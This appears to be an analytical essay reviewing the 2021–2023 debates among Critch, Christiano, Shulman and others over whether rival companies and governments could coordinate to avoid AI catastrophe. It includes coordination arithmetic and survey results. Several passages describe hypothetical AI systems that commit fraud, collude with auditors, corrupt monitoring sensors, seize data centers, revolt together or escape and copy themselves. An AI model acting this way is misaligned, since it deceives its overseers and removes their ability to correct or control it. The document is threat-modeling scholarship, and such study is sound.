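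One commenter was more hopeful, because people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The commenter expected the hard part to be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and which policies would prevent it. AI might help with both, and a gradual process would leave time to use it. Another commenter asked how people could keep protecting human industries once they had no economic, political or military power left. Critch replied that he had no answer for that situation, because humans must almost by definition keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

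## April 2021: the dispute over whether boards and governments could strike a bargain

No government in the stories in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* proposes a treaty to slow automation. In the comments, Christiano, Kosoy and Shulman took up the question of why rivals who were all losing control would not agree to stop. All three thought AI systems that really served their owners would help those owners avoid disaster. Critch thought owners with such systems could still fail to make a deal. He had meant the stories as examples of bargaining failure, and said he should have used that phrase more often because readers had missed the point.

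### Why wouldn't an AI chief executive warn its board?

In the Production Web, automated companies prosper while their shareholders die along with everyone else. Kosoy concluded that the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they did not serve their owners.

Christiano asked what an aligned AI chief executive, one trying to help its company's shareholders, would do at each step of the story. It could still replace every worker, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival. Competition may force it to do all this without determining how the proceeds are used. When food and oxygen run short, it could work as hard to secure them as the companies in the story work to secure factories and electricity. Long before that, it could explain to the board where things were heading.

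Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even today. A company can raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or ruining a competitor its shareholders also own. An AI system that maximized the share price would do these things too. But investors who own shares in both competitors lose when one ruins the other, so they already have a reason to want a truce.

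Critch replied that by this point the board would have told its AI chief executive not to wait for it. At first the board and the system hold regular "alignment check-ins", where the board says what it wants and corrects the system's mistakes. These meetings are slow and make the company less competitive, so the board asks for fewer of them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to arrange it.

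This is the same as the two-firm game, except that check-ins replace human review. The system obeys its instructions throughout, and people make the dangerous choice because they expect their competitors to make it too.

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that a number very close to 1 can become tiny when multiplied by itself many times. If each decision has a 99.99 percent chance of being what the owner wants, the chance of getting 10,000 decisions right in a row is about 37 percent, and the chance of getting a million right is practically zero. But the calculation doesn't allow for anyone correcting a mistake. A system that was trying to help would look for its own errors and reverse the ones it could, so many small errors need not add up to a disaster.

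Christiano thought the system in this story was plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants, and it knows that its actions will lead to the board members' deaths. Christiano compared it to someone who takes your property and returns it only if you check on them every day. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining, but thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that the systems were misaligned.

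### How much does a check-in cost?

Critch and Christiano were partly arguing about a definition, but another commenter suggested that they also disagreed about a factual question, namely how much effort a check-in takes. If a few people can complete a check-in within a couple of days, a system that needs one is only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become uneconomic.

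This creates a difficulty for Critch. If check-ins take little work, a company gains little by dropping them, but if they take a lot, the system must need a lot of correction, which makes it harder to call it highly aligned. The best reply is that check-ins take little work but a lot of time. Two days of meetings might cost almost nothing in salaries and still lose a company thousands of deals if its competitors negotiate in seconds. That is plausible for trading, but much less so for deciding whether to build a factory on farmland. Critch did not estimate how much business a company would lose, and Christiano did not show that anyone could build a system that would stay faithful without check-ins.

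Critch's only hint about why the boards couldn't agree was a bracketed remark referring readers to antitrust law. Antitrust law may well keep companies from jointly promising to slow down, but it does not stop a government from requiring all of them to hold check-ins. A board that wanted its competitors to slow down would have good reason to lobby for such a rule. The argument about boards therefore also depends on governments failing to act, either because they don't understand the problem or because they fear losing ground to foreign companies.

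### Letting the AI systems negotiate

Kosoy thought aligned AI systems might solve the bargaining problem themselves. As she summarized Critch's position, keeping AI aligned makes it somewhat less capable, so competition pushes uncooperative systems to give up alignment. Cooperative systems would instead make deals to stay aligned, so researchers need to find out how to build them. Kosoy saw merit in this, but suggested that people with aligned systems could ask those systems to design the cooperative ones. She added that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw a small chance that others were doing the same.

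In the two-firm game, a conditional commitment to keep review can be worthwhile even if the rival is unlikely to have made one. Suppose a company's AI system can commit to keep review if it confirms that the rival's system will too, and to drop it otherwise. If the rival has made the same commitment, each company gets 3 instead of 1. If the rival always drops review, both drop it and the company gets 1, as it would have without the commitment. If setting up the commitment lowers the company's payoff by 0.1, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival has made one is above 5 percent.

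This works only if each system can reliably tell what the other will do. Otherwise a company that kept review might get 0 because its rival dropped it. Critch hoped technical research could make such transparency possible, and gave the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A smart contract can easily check whether a payment has arrived, but it would be much harder for one to check whether a board had really understood what its AI system was doing.

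Another commenter asked why an AI chief executive in the story doesn't tell its board what is likely to happen if everyone keeps accelerating, propose a deal, and then take the proposal to other companies, where similar systems might be making the same case. Critch wrote elsewhere in the thread that the systems succeed at bargaining over simple goals, such as higher production, but fail over complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

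This is partly right, because companies can write a contract for a thousand tons of steel much more easily than one for human flourishing. Christiano had made a similar point in 2019 about goals that are easy to measure. But the boards need only a contract in which each company promises, say, to have people approve all purchases of farmland, and that isn't much harder to write than a contract for steel.

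A third commenter tried to construct a clearer example, in which two mostly aligned AI systems each care 90 percent about human values and 10 percent about controlling resources. Training has taught each system to choose its best response to whatever the other does, and the only stable outcome is a ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable. But the commenter thought that systems so bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources, since they might cripple each other in a fight. Critch's scenario requires companies that negotiate very well in business but very badly when their owners' lives are at stake.

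Critch did not think cooperation alone would be enough, and he agreed with Rohin Shah that the stories would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either coordination or intent alignment. He described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment.

### When is a system good enough to release?

Whether better alignment research would prevent the failure also depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Critch thought they release it once it is reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage. A system could meet that standard without being safe in a world full of similar systems. He therefore expected more reliable methods to bring the release forward without making the released system much safer.

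Christiano found this hard to reconcile with the stories, in which companies choose less reliable systems because they are more capable. If companies weigh reliability against other qualities, better research should change what they release. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability score reaches 90. A research advance that adds 3 points lets the company release the system sooner, but still at 90. If the company instead requires reliability and speed to add up to 150, the same advance might let it release a system that scores 93 on reliability and 57 on speed, rather than 90 and 60.

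They also disagreed about whether companies would solve alignment without outside help. Critch thought large technology companies would obviously try to make their systems do what they wanted, so a new researcher could do more good by working on bargaining. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment and that the field would be hard to expand quickly. He also expected companies to be fairly happy with a misaligned system as long as it performed well in audits and pleased the board.

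Evidence from inside companies could have helped settle the dispute, but Critch noted that non-disclosure agreements covered much of the relevant information about the companies' plans and standards. Both men agreed to leave the question open.

### The cost of caring about people

Critch worried that owners who want only to acquire more resources tend to win out over owners who want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that the purely acquisitive owners would gain ground, but thought they would do so very slowly. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99 percent of their income, and someone who spends a little more on living well reinvests 95 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, the second person's share of the world will have fallen "by about half".

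That person would actually do somewhat better. If growth is proportional to saving, their wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and their share falls by about 31 percent. If we instead multiply their share by 95/99 each time the economy doubles, which it does about 13.3 times, their share falls by about 42 percent. Either way, they become thousands of times richer and keep more than half of their original share.

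But the example assumes that people are willing to live on 5 percent of their income. Christiano noted elsewhere in the thread that the world saves only about 25 percent. If some people kept saving 25 percent while others saved nearly everything, the first group's wealth would grow only about tenfold while the second group's grew 10,000-fold. People who spend 75 percent of their income would have to consume less to live on 5 percent, unless their income had first grown 15-fold. Christiano thought a small part of people's initial wealth would be enough to give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life. This is plausible if growth is fast enough, since income that grows by 30 percent a year grows 15-fold in a little over ten years.

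A rival that can grow faster from the same savings is a greater threat. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 20 percent. After ten years, the first is about 2.2 times as large as the second. After about 35 years, when the first has grown 10,000-fold, it is nearly 17 times as large as the second.

Feeding and housing people is like saving a little less, but making an AI system wait for a board's approval is more like growing more slowly. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about an earlier period, when people who ignored human values might quickly pull ahead. Christiano thought a well-aligned system could act at full speed and still respond to its owners' wishes, so a company would have to slow down only if alignment was hard. Neither estimated how much more slowly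 a supervised company or country would grow. A gap of one percentage point a year would leave decades to negotiate, whereas a gap of ten might leave only a few years.

Christiano also thought governments could offset small differences in growth, since taxes already move a lot of money from people who save more to people who save less. Low-tax countries might gradually gain on others, but he expected this to matter much less than what countries take from one another in war. He thought the most obvious ways competition could do serious harm were a war or a race to claim resources in space, so he wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to make to prevent such wars.

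A company that can't cover its costs closes, but a country with a slow economy usually survives unless a stronger one attacks it. A country that felt safe from attack could therefore keep people in charge even if its neighbors did not. A credible peace agreement might partly replace an agreement to limit automation.

### Two cultures

Christiano asked where the early advantage would come from. Critch answered with a story about two competing cultures, A and B, which both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Inside A, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business than about people, and its AI systems do what it wants. The group comes to dominate public debate in A and makes A more productive, for example by automating whole companies. A then begins to threaten B. By this time A's leaders have little power over the group, so B lets a similar group develop to keep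 up. Power gradually passes to people who care little whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control as well.

The leaders of A and B never meet about this, because each change is too subtle to alarm them. Critch argued that small advantages could still add up over time. They can, but the smaller they are, the longer the leaders have to notice. If A grows by 5 percent a year and B by 4 percent, A is about 10 percent larger than B after ten years and 61 percent larger after fifty. B's leaders would surely notice they were falling behind well before then. The story is more convincing if they notice the gap but mistake its cause, perhaps crediting A's success to better schools or lower taxes.

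Christiano was not persuaded that the group would win. He argued that people who care about human welfare can also invest most of their money in gaining influence, and that the little they spend on other people shouldn't hold them back much. If the group gets ahead because it is willing to use badly aligned AI, the cause is an alignment failure. He also raised the possibility, suggested by Wei Dai, that shared goals make cooperation easier, so that a group with identical values could share research without bargaining.

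Critch thought this was probably close to what he meant. Organizations in B that wanted more influence would often find it easiest to copy or invest in the efficient organizations in A. The efficient organizations would then be present in both A and B and share a simple goal, so they would cooperate well and overwhelm the cultures that had created them.

Christiano replied that this explained how the group might keep a lead but not how it got one. He added that it didn't match the Production Web, where companies compete with one another for profit. He asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China each have a widget industry. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese companies for free would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate companies that gave their methods away. Selling the methods would also be better for the United States. Christiano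 could not see why the two widget industries would coordinate better than the two countries.

Critch answered that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. He expected that the parts of a company best at such deals would also be fast, simple and less concerned with human survival, and would gradually take over the company. His example shows that companies can find profitable trades, which nobody had denied, but not that they would find such trades more easily than governments would find a way to stay alive. Critch said he planned to write a new post to clear up the main confusions.

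The weakest part of the story may be that A's leaders lose power over their own citizens before they realize they need it. A treaty between A and B would do little good if neither government could enforce it at home. The citizens A can't control resemble the successionists in Critch's 2024 forecast. In both cases, a government's first task is to control a minority that doesn't share its aims.

### Shulman on the power of a few governments

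Shulman thought governments would have that control. He gave rough figures for economic output:

| | Output per year |
|---|---|
| United States | more than $20 trillion |
| United States, its NATO allies and Japan | more than $40 trillion |
| China | more than $14 trillion |
| World | more than $130 trillion |

In these figures, the American alliance and China together account for about 42 percent of the world total. The true share is probably higher, because the world figure appears to adjust for lower prices in poorer countries and the national figures do not. Shulman added that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

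These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have legal authority over their corporations and the physical power to coerce them. Shulman argued that they are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to bear a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of everyone else.

Shulman argued that a government's own AI system would warn the country's leaders of an approaching catastrophe if intent alignment worked well enough to keep it from blatantly lying about one. The system would tell them that a conflict, or a country that lets dangerous AI develop without regulation, could kill them and everyone they govern. It could also help them stop an AI company that tried to overthrow the government. Shulman therefore agreed that good intent alignment would basically prevent the Production Web.

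Shulman made an exception for the possibility that AI might allow tiny companies and countries to match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could stop them. A bargain among a few governments would then no longer protect anyone. The later post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly argued that people could probably survive with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, but it found no workable solution to the wider problem among those that commenters proposed.

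The argument about capacity is strong, but most of Shulman's evidence concerns what great powers can do to companies and small countries. The United States and China can't coerce each other in the same way. Shulman conceded that the two might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

The advisers may also arrive too late, because governments might have to decide whether to slow down before anyone had built an AI system they could trust. The argument doesn't cover how they would reach agreement then. Shulman recognized that the more important coordination problems seemed to come earlier, among the people developing the technology. He also pointed out that competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. One party could release a dangerous system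 that outcompeted the others because it had avoided the alignment tax.

Officials within a government may also want different things from its AI system. A commenter in another discussion imagined officials fighting over whether their system should put world peace or national interests first. In this scenario, the system ends up with muddled instructions that different factions keep trying to rewrite. Such a system might warn everyone of the danger and still not help the government agree on a response.

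### Nuclear restraint or climate policy?

Shulman expected leaders to treat extinction from AI more like nuclear war than like climate change. He argued that the great powers have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons because their own survival was at stake, whereas cutting emissions at the ideal time would require them to care about people in other countries and future generations.

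Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and saves the world 40, of which the country gets 15 percent, or 6. The country would lose 4 by acting, so it would rather leave the job to others. With AI, a leader who expects to die in a catastrophe can't leave most of the loss to other people. This makes an agreement much more attractive, but acting alone is no more useful, since a country can slow down and its people may still die if its rival carries on.

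One weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that the restraint Shulman described was about using them. The superpowers went on building and improving them for decades, and only partly agreed to limit them. Handing one more decision to AI is more like building another missile than firing one, because no single handover kills everybody. Leaders can refuse to start a war they know would be fatal and still take many smaller risks that lead to one.

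Another commenter had independently made the same comparison and thought warning shots would give more reason for hope. If dangerous AI systems caused a series of worsening accidents, the commenter thought it unrealistic to expect governments to deploy far more powerful ones anyway, and likened this to the United States and the Soviet Union using nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage. The commenter also argued, following the researcher Anders Sandberg, that the large number of nuclear near misses suggests that something was pushing events away from the worst outcome.

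If there had been 20 nuclear near misses and each had a 20 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 1 percent. With a 2 percent chance each time, it would have been 67 percent. The fact that no nuclear war happened is therefore some evidence that people were careful when it mattered. But officials in a nuclear crisis knew what they were trying to prevent, while in Christiano's 2019 account, influence-seeking AI systems might give no comparable warning.

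### Critch's odds in 2021

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China would not race to the bottom. Critch himself put the chance of such a race this century at 10 percent or more. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and let its economic activity become more dangerous, until humanity dies out without having chosen to. He put the chance that a single system or group would take over the world at no more than about 3 percent.

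Both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years. Critch attributed the fall to AI researchers' greater willingness to discuss harmful outcomes and to pressure from governments to regulate the technology industry. He was less pessimistic in 2021 than his stories suggest, and much less pessimistic than he was in 2024.

Critch gave no calculation for either number. He wrote in the same thread that humanity was on track to fail at the bargaining problem without significant new progress on helping AI systems bargain. This warning sounds worse than 10 percent because 10 percent was only his minimum and allowed for the chance that people would make that progress.

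Shulman replied that reasonably effective intent alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk", but he gave no percentage for the race. The two views can be reconciled because Shulman was describing a world where alignment works, while Critch was estimating the overall risk. Suppose people have a 40 percent chance of solving alignment, and a race has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction if they do and a 16 percent chance if they don't. The overall chance of extinction from a race is then 10 percent, so someone with these beliefs could agree with both men.

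They disagreed more clearly about what to do. Critch wanted more technical research on how AI systems bargain, including experiments in which many systems learn together. Shulman doubted that this would help much, since aligned systems could do the research themselves once they were smart enough.

### Advisers who are honestly wrong

One commenter rewrote Critch's Flash War to try to show that honest AI advisers might not be enough. In this version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are very good at making them. The systems, trying to help, threaten automatic retaliation, tell their leaders about it, and sincerely advise them that this is the safest strategy. Something then triggers the retaliation, and the leaders either have no time to intervene or decide that their best chance is to keep trusting the systems. Both the leaders and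 the systems believe throughout that they are doing the right thing.

Shulman's argument depends on the AI advisers being right as well as honest. He found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. An AI system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting a nuclear war. Bargaining could still fail, but the system should have warned its leaders of the risk and given them realistic odds.

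The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see that AI systems outperformed people in many areas and assume that this was one of them. Competition could make them deploy the systems before testing them properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. And if leaders did judge their systems well, this might be because researchers had already done the work on cooperation that Shulman thought unnecessary, such as building realistic simulations of a crisis.

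Shulman is probably right that very capable systems would forecast well in areas where they had plenty of feedback, but there has never been a war between two automated militaries for them to learn from. A system could be right about thousands of elections, harvests and border disputes and still misjudge how another country's AI would respond to a threat. Leaders who relied on it would have little reason to doubt it until the first crisis. The commenter added that even leaders who could switch the system off might not dare to once a war had started, for fear that the enemy's machines would win while the leaders were deciding what to do.

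## April 2021: Christiano's story in which regulation and treaties work for a while

Governments do little to restrain AI in Critch's stories but a good deal in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where people lose control anyway. Christiano wrote his story a few months before Critch's post appeared, and the post only reminded him to publish it.

In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story was at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If difficulty and competence were independent, the chance that both would be at least this extreme would be 1 to 4 percent. The story is therefore most useful as a test of whether good institutions would be enough if alignment turned out to be hard.

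The failure also looks different from those of 2019. People keep repairing their proxies, and by every measure things go well until the end. The AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, which is for people to judge the results favorably, rather than secretly seeking influence as some do in Part II of *What failure looks like*. The word "outer" in the title means that the trouble lies in the goal people trained the systems to pursue. Christiano said in the comments that every machine in the story is misaligned, because none of them aims for people to really get what they want.

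### Problems that people fix

The story begins with an investment boom. AI systems run factories, design robots, manage investments and help plan for war. People can no longer follow the reasons for the systems' decisions, so they judge them by results, such as whether Amazon pays its shareholders or whether US cities survive in war games.

Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine.

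People correct all this fairly easily. They penalize AI systems whenever someone later discovers a fraud, so the systems learn to avoid anything people would eventually catch. They also audit the auditors and add satellites and cameras. Christiano explained the weakness of this method in a December 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee cheats to get a good weekly review, the manager can start looking back after a month as well. This fixes every problem the manager has seen. Any problem that remains takes longer to surface or is more elaborate than those seen before, so it is hard to persuade people that it exists.

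Governments then deal with a more frightening problem, which is that drones are becoming able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traceable to a person or company. Before the problem becomes unmanageable, governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable, with more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and complete inventories of everyone who could build a deadly drone. Someone now has to answer for the damage, and AI systems learn not to cause it. In the two-firm game, making attacks traceable is like making a fine more likely.

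States also sign treaties that prevent some of the worst offenses. Christiano doesn't say what the treaties cover or how states negotiated them, but the rivals in his story can evidently reach some agreements and keep them.

### Rules that cost little

These successes are easier to achieve than they look, because the drone rules do not significantly reduce US competitiveness. In the story, people can tell whether a proposal would reduce it, and they strongly prefer proposals that don't. A country would also want to trace drones even if its rivals did nothing, because this makes its own cities safer. The story therefore doesn't show whether rivals would accept a limit that required them to give up a lot.

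For a while, people still understand the automated economy well enough to shut it down, scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on, but stopping would require large sacrifices. Christiano compares their position to being on a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and is still accelerating. A country that stopped alone would have to accept "military irrelevance", and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this.

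Christiano supports this claim better than his 2019 claim that states that slow down fall behind, because he describes armies and arms factories that depend on AI. But it is still a claim about one state stopping alone, since he specifies that the forecasts are for a halt that China does not join.

If competitiveness means a country's position relative to its rival, a joint halt might barely reduce it. Suppose the American and Chinese economies start at the same size, and AI would make the American one grow by 30 percent a year and the Chinese one by 25 percent. After five years, the American economy would be about 22 percent larger than China's. If only the United States stopped growing, China's economy would be about three times the size of America's. If both stopped, they would stay the same size, so the United States would give up a modest lead and China would be better placed than if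 neither had stopped. Leaders who rejected every measure that would put them far behind would have to reject a unilateral halt but not a joint one.

### Why don't the two countries stop together?

Christiano gives no direct reason for the lack of a joint halt. Nobody in the story proposes one, so no government refuses it or cheats on it. But he explains why the public might not demand one. People are getting beautiful new homes and great products, society seems to be improving for the first time in a while, and it isn't clear what the harm is. Later, most people are resigned to the situation and fairly happy with it.

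This would explain why governments saw nothing to negotiate about. It fits the defense officials less well, because they are frightened from the beginning and have no idea what an automated war would be like. Their first priority is to make sure the boom goes as fast in the United States as in China. If Chinese officials felt the same way, both sides might have been relieved to slow down.

In the comments, a reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop until people understood the technology better, with AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. When the reader asked what would make this infeasible, Christiano replied that he didn't think it was, and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. In another comment he listed things that could have prevented the disaster, including better alignment methods, more forward-looking leaders, a competent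 world government, and deals made in anticipation of the danger. So he assumed for the sake of the plot that the two countries would not stop together, without arguing that they couldn't.

Other writers have since challenged that assumption. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast with Kevin Frazier and in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A scenario in which the two countries agree has to specify what the agreement would contain, though it is no better as evidence than a scenario in which they don't agree.

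### Treaties that nobody can check

In Christiano's story, people can tell that the treaties at least partly work, because nobody is dying, but they don't know what the treaties really do. Academics study them much as biologists study a complex organism they have little hope of understanding, and sometimes suggest small improvements.

The monitoring has the same problem. AI systems build the sensors, maintain them and interpret what they record, and these systems' only real goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. The only way to find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons is to ask another AI system. People who take the factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out.

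For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Eventually nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be skeptical always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people understand. Then the monitoring breaks down completely, though the reports still look perfect. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centers, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

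By this point, good news is not evidence that a treaty is working. Suppose officials think a treaty is as likely to be failing as working, and either kind would produce the same clean reports. After a clean report, the chance that the treaty is working is still 50 percent. If an independent check that would expose half of all failing treaties then finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 67 percent.

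More monitors don't help much if they all have the same flaw. If ten inspectors each miss a violation 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will miss it only once in 10 billion cases. If there is a 1 percent chance that they share a flaw that hides the violation, they will all miss it in about one in 100 cases.

A reader asked why some inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, people would already have trained systems to do so. The plot must therefore involve steps that don't look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every hidden problem. He acknowledged that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view.

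The story therefore depends on an assumption that the earlier accounts left mostly in the background, which is that for an agreement to work, the parties must be able to verify it independently of the systems they are trying to control. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, one government hides weapons from another, whereas in Christiano's story both governments might be sincere and still be deceived by their own machines. More trust between Washington and Beijing would not help, and neither would more inspectors if they relied on the same AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, which considers how AI agents might carry out international agreements, raises a related worry that agents could exploit a treaty's loopholes whether or not a state had ordered them to.

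The assumption also depends on alignment being unsolved. Christiano said that aligned watchdogs would explain to people how the sensors might fail and advise them on how to prevent it. Governments could then rely on AI inspectors as they now rely on human experts. If nobody can build such inspectors, timing matters a great deal, because an early halt would probably be much easier to check than a later treaty about what the machines may do. People can often tell whether a factory is running even if they can't tell what it is for.

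### How fast, and how competent?

Christiano set his story in a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to a point where AI transforms everything. That felt a bit fast to him, and his own guess was between 3 and 30 years. He thought a much faster change would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

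The speed of the handover depends partly on what is technically possible and partly on regulation. Christiano asked whether competition between the United States and China would lead to very fast adoption, and whether governments would really let companies build factories that people only pretended to understand. An agreement could therefore do a lot of good without stopping the handover. If it stretched the process from three years to ten, researchers would have more than three times as long to work on alignment before the monitoring became incomprehensible.

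Christiano also doubted that real societies would be as competent and unified as the one in the story. He thought there was a likely family of stories in which things fall apart much earlier, with people yelling at each other while AI systems commit fraud and steal, and the means of correcting this breaking down as civilization collapses. He didn't work out such a story, so he didn't explain why people would cope so badly. If he is right, strong institutions would solve some problems that weak ones might not, but could still fail later.

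### Taking decisions back

Filan asked why people couldn't stop delegating to AI once they saw it going badly. Christiano gave two reasons. First, they might have no other way to get things done as efficiently, so opting out might be "a very hard coordination problem". Second, the AI systems could eventually stop them. He imagined a world of 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems about as capable as people, in which AI runs most of the militaries that matter. An agreement could solve the first problem, but only if people reached it before the second arose. Christiano's best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labor obsolete.

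Christiano didn't expect people to resist much. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but can never find out why nothing happens or whom to hold accountable.

He also worried that people might not know what to ask for. If a risk has an obvious remedy, society has at least a reasonable chance of adopting it. But if experts could say only that people should be scared and perhaps do less, he expected everyone to reply that "someone else will do it even worse than us". Even rivals willing to stop together would struggle to design an agreement if nobody could say what to stop doing.

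In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk given at a workshop, Christiano pointed out that people would depend on AI to watch other AI even if things went well. One misbehaving system is usually not a problem, because the others can stop it or alert people, but many systems might turn against humans at once. Each system has reason to behave as long as it expects the others to side with humans, but can safely join a revolt if it expects the others to do so. A war could trigger a revolt, as in his 2019 story, because people would find it harder to notice problems and intervene.

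In Christiano's optimistic version, people wait until they have good reason to trust AI systems before giving them a lot of power. He didn't say how rivals would get one another to wait. He also doubted that strange behavior by AI systems would stop anyone. If a language model threatened to kill a user's family, he would love people to give up on language models, but he didn't expect them to.

### Pauses and responsible scaling

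By 2023 Christiano was talking more directly about what companies and governments should do. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel asked him how much the danger depended on races between countries or companies. Christiano thought competition was the most likely reason people wouldn't switch off AI systems when something first went badly wrong, since it is "very, very expensive to unilaterally disarm", especially during a war. He also expected competition to be a big reason people would use systems they couldn't control or understand in the first place.

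He then described a weakness in any agreement to limit the use of AI. Even if all governments agreed not to let AI fight wars, an escaped AI system would not be bound by the agreement. It could copy itself, seize military equipment and recruit human helpers. As AI improves, the gap grows between what people allow themselves to do with it and what such a system could do. The parties would therefore have to guard against stolen and escaped systems as well as one another.

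In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that a world united around minimizing catastrophic risk could reduce it significantly with a long, global and well-enforced pause on the most advanced AI, including limits on making some computing hardware. He thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. He was less sure about the effects of a pause in the West alone while hardware production continued, because development might move to countries with looser rules and companies could use the extra hardware to catch up quickly afterward.

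Christiano told Patel that if developers slowed down by a year now, they might later make up half or even two-thirds of the delay, leaving a gain of four to six months. He still thought a pause would be good on balance because governments were starting to prepare, but that it would do more harm than good if companies kept adding hardware throughout.

Christiano did not want a global pause to be the only option, so he promoted responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that a developer uses such a policy to specify what level of AI capability it can handle safely and when it would have to stop until its protections improved. METR and Christiano both said voluntary commitments would not be enough. Patel asked whether these policies would just slow the most careful companies. Christiano accepted that a company might have to compromise if its rivals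 were reckless, but thought it should still publish what it would do in a better world. Outsiders could then see how the rivals differed, and governments would have a model for regulation.

Christiano estimated that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. When a commenter objected that this was far too optimistic, he said he was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that didn't join. The commenter thought even a strong treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 to 50 percent, mainly because alignment might be too hard to solve in the extra time the treaty provided. Another commenter thought regulation was pointless because China would never comply. One person replied that countries could make access to advanced chips conditional on international verification.

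Christiano replied to the first commenter that people might not need to solve alignment during a pause. He thought that if they understood the danger well enough, there was perhaps a 50 percent chance they could hold off on AI development for many years, until other technologies or better institutions arrived.

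## Since mid-2021: which failure stories survive if rivals can agree

Critch's Production Web emphasizes a failure of coordination, while the title of Christiano's April 2021 story emphasizes a failure of intent alignment. Rohin Shah thought neither story was plausible without both failures, and Critch agreed.

On this view, the risk is roughly the chance that both failures happen. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the risk is 25 percent. Halving either chance cuts the risk to 12.5 percent, so people should work on whichever they can reduce more easily. Shah guessed that for technical researchers this was intent alignment, but thought a researcher's own interests should matter more. Critch wanted people to work on both, and complained that almost everyone who was worried about existential risk was working on alignment.

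Shah's verdict leaves out timing. An agreement that rivals reach before they depend on AI might achieve much more than the same agreement ten years later.

### What researchers expected

Researchers had not settled on one kind of failure. Clarke, apc and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the answers of 75 AI safety and governance researchers, out of 135 they had contacted in August 2020. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that the catastrophe had happened in each of these ways:

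- One AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world.
- Developers accidentally trained several AI systems to seek influence, and humans died out or lost all their influence (Part II of *What failure looks like*).
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure, and humans permanently lost some of their influence (Part I).
- Humans fought a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
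- Someone intentionally misused AI.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. But the researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 89 percent of the researchers gave 10 percent or less to at least two scenarios. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

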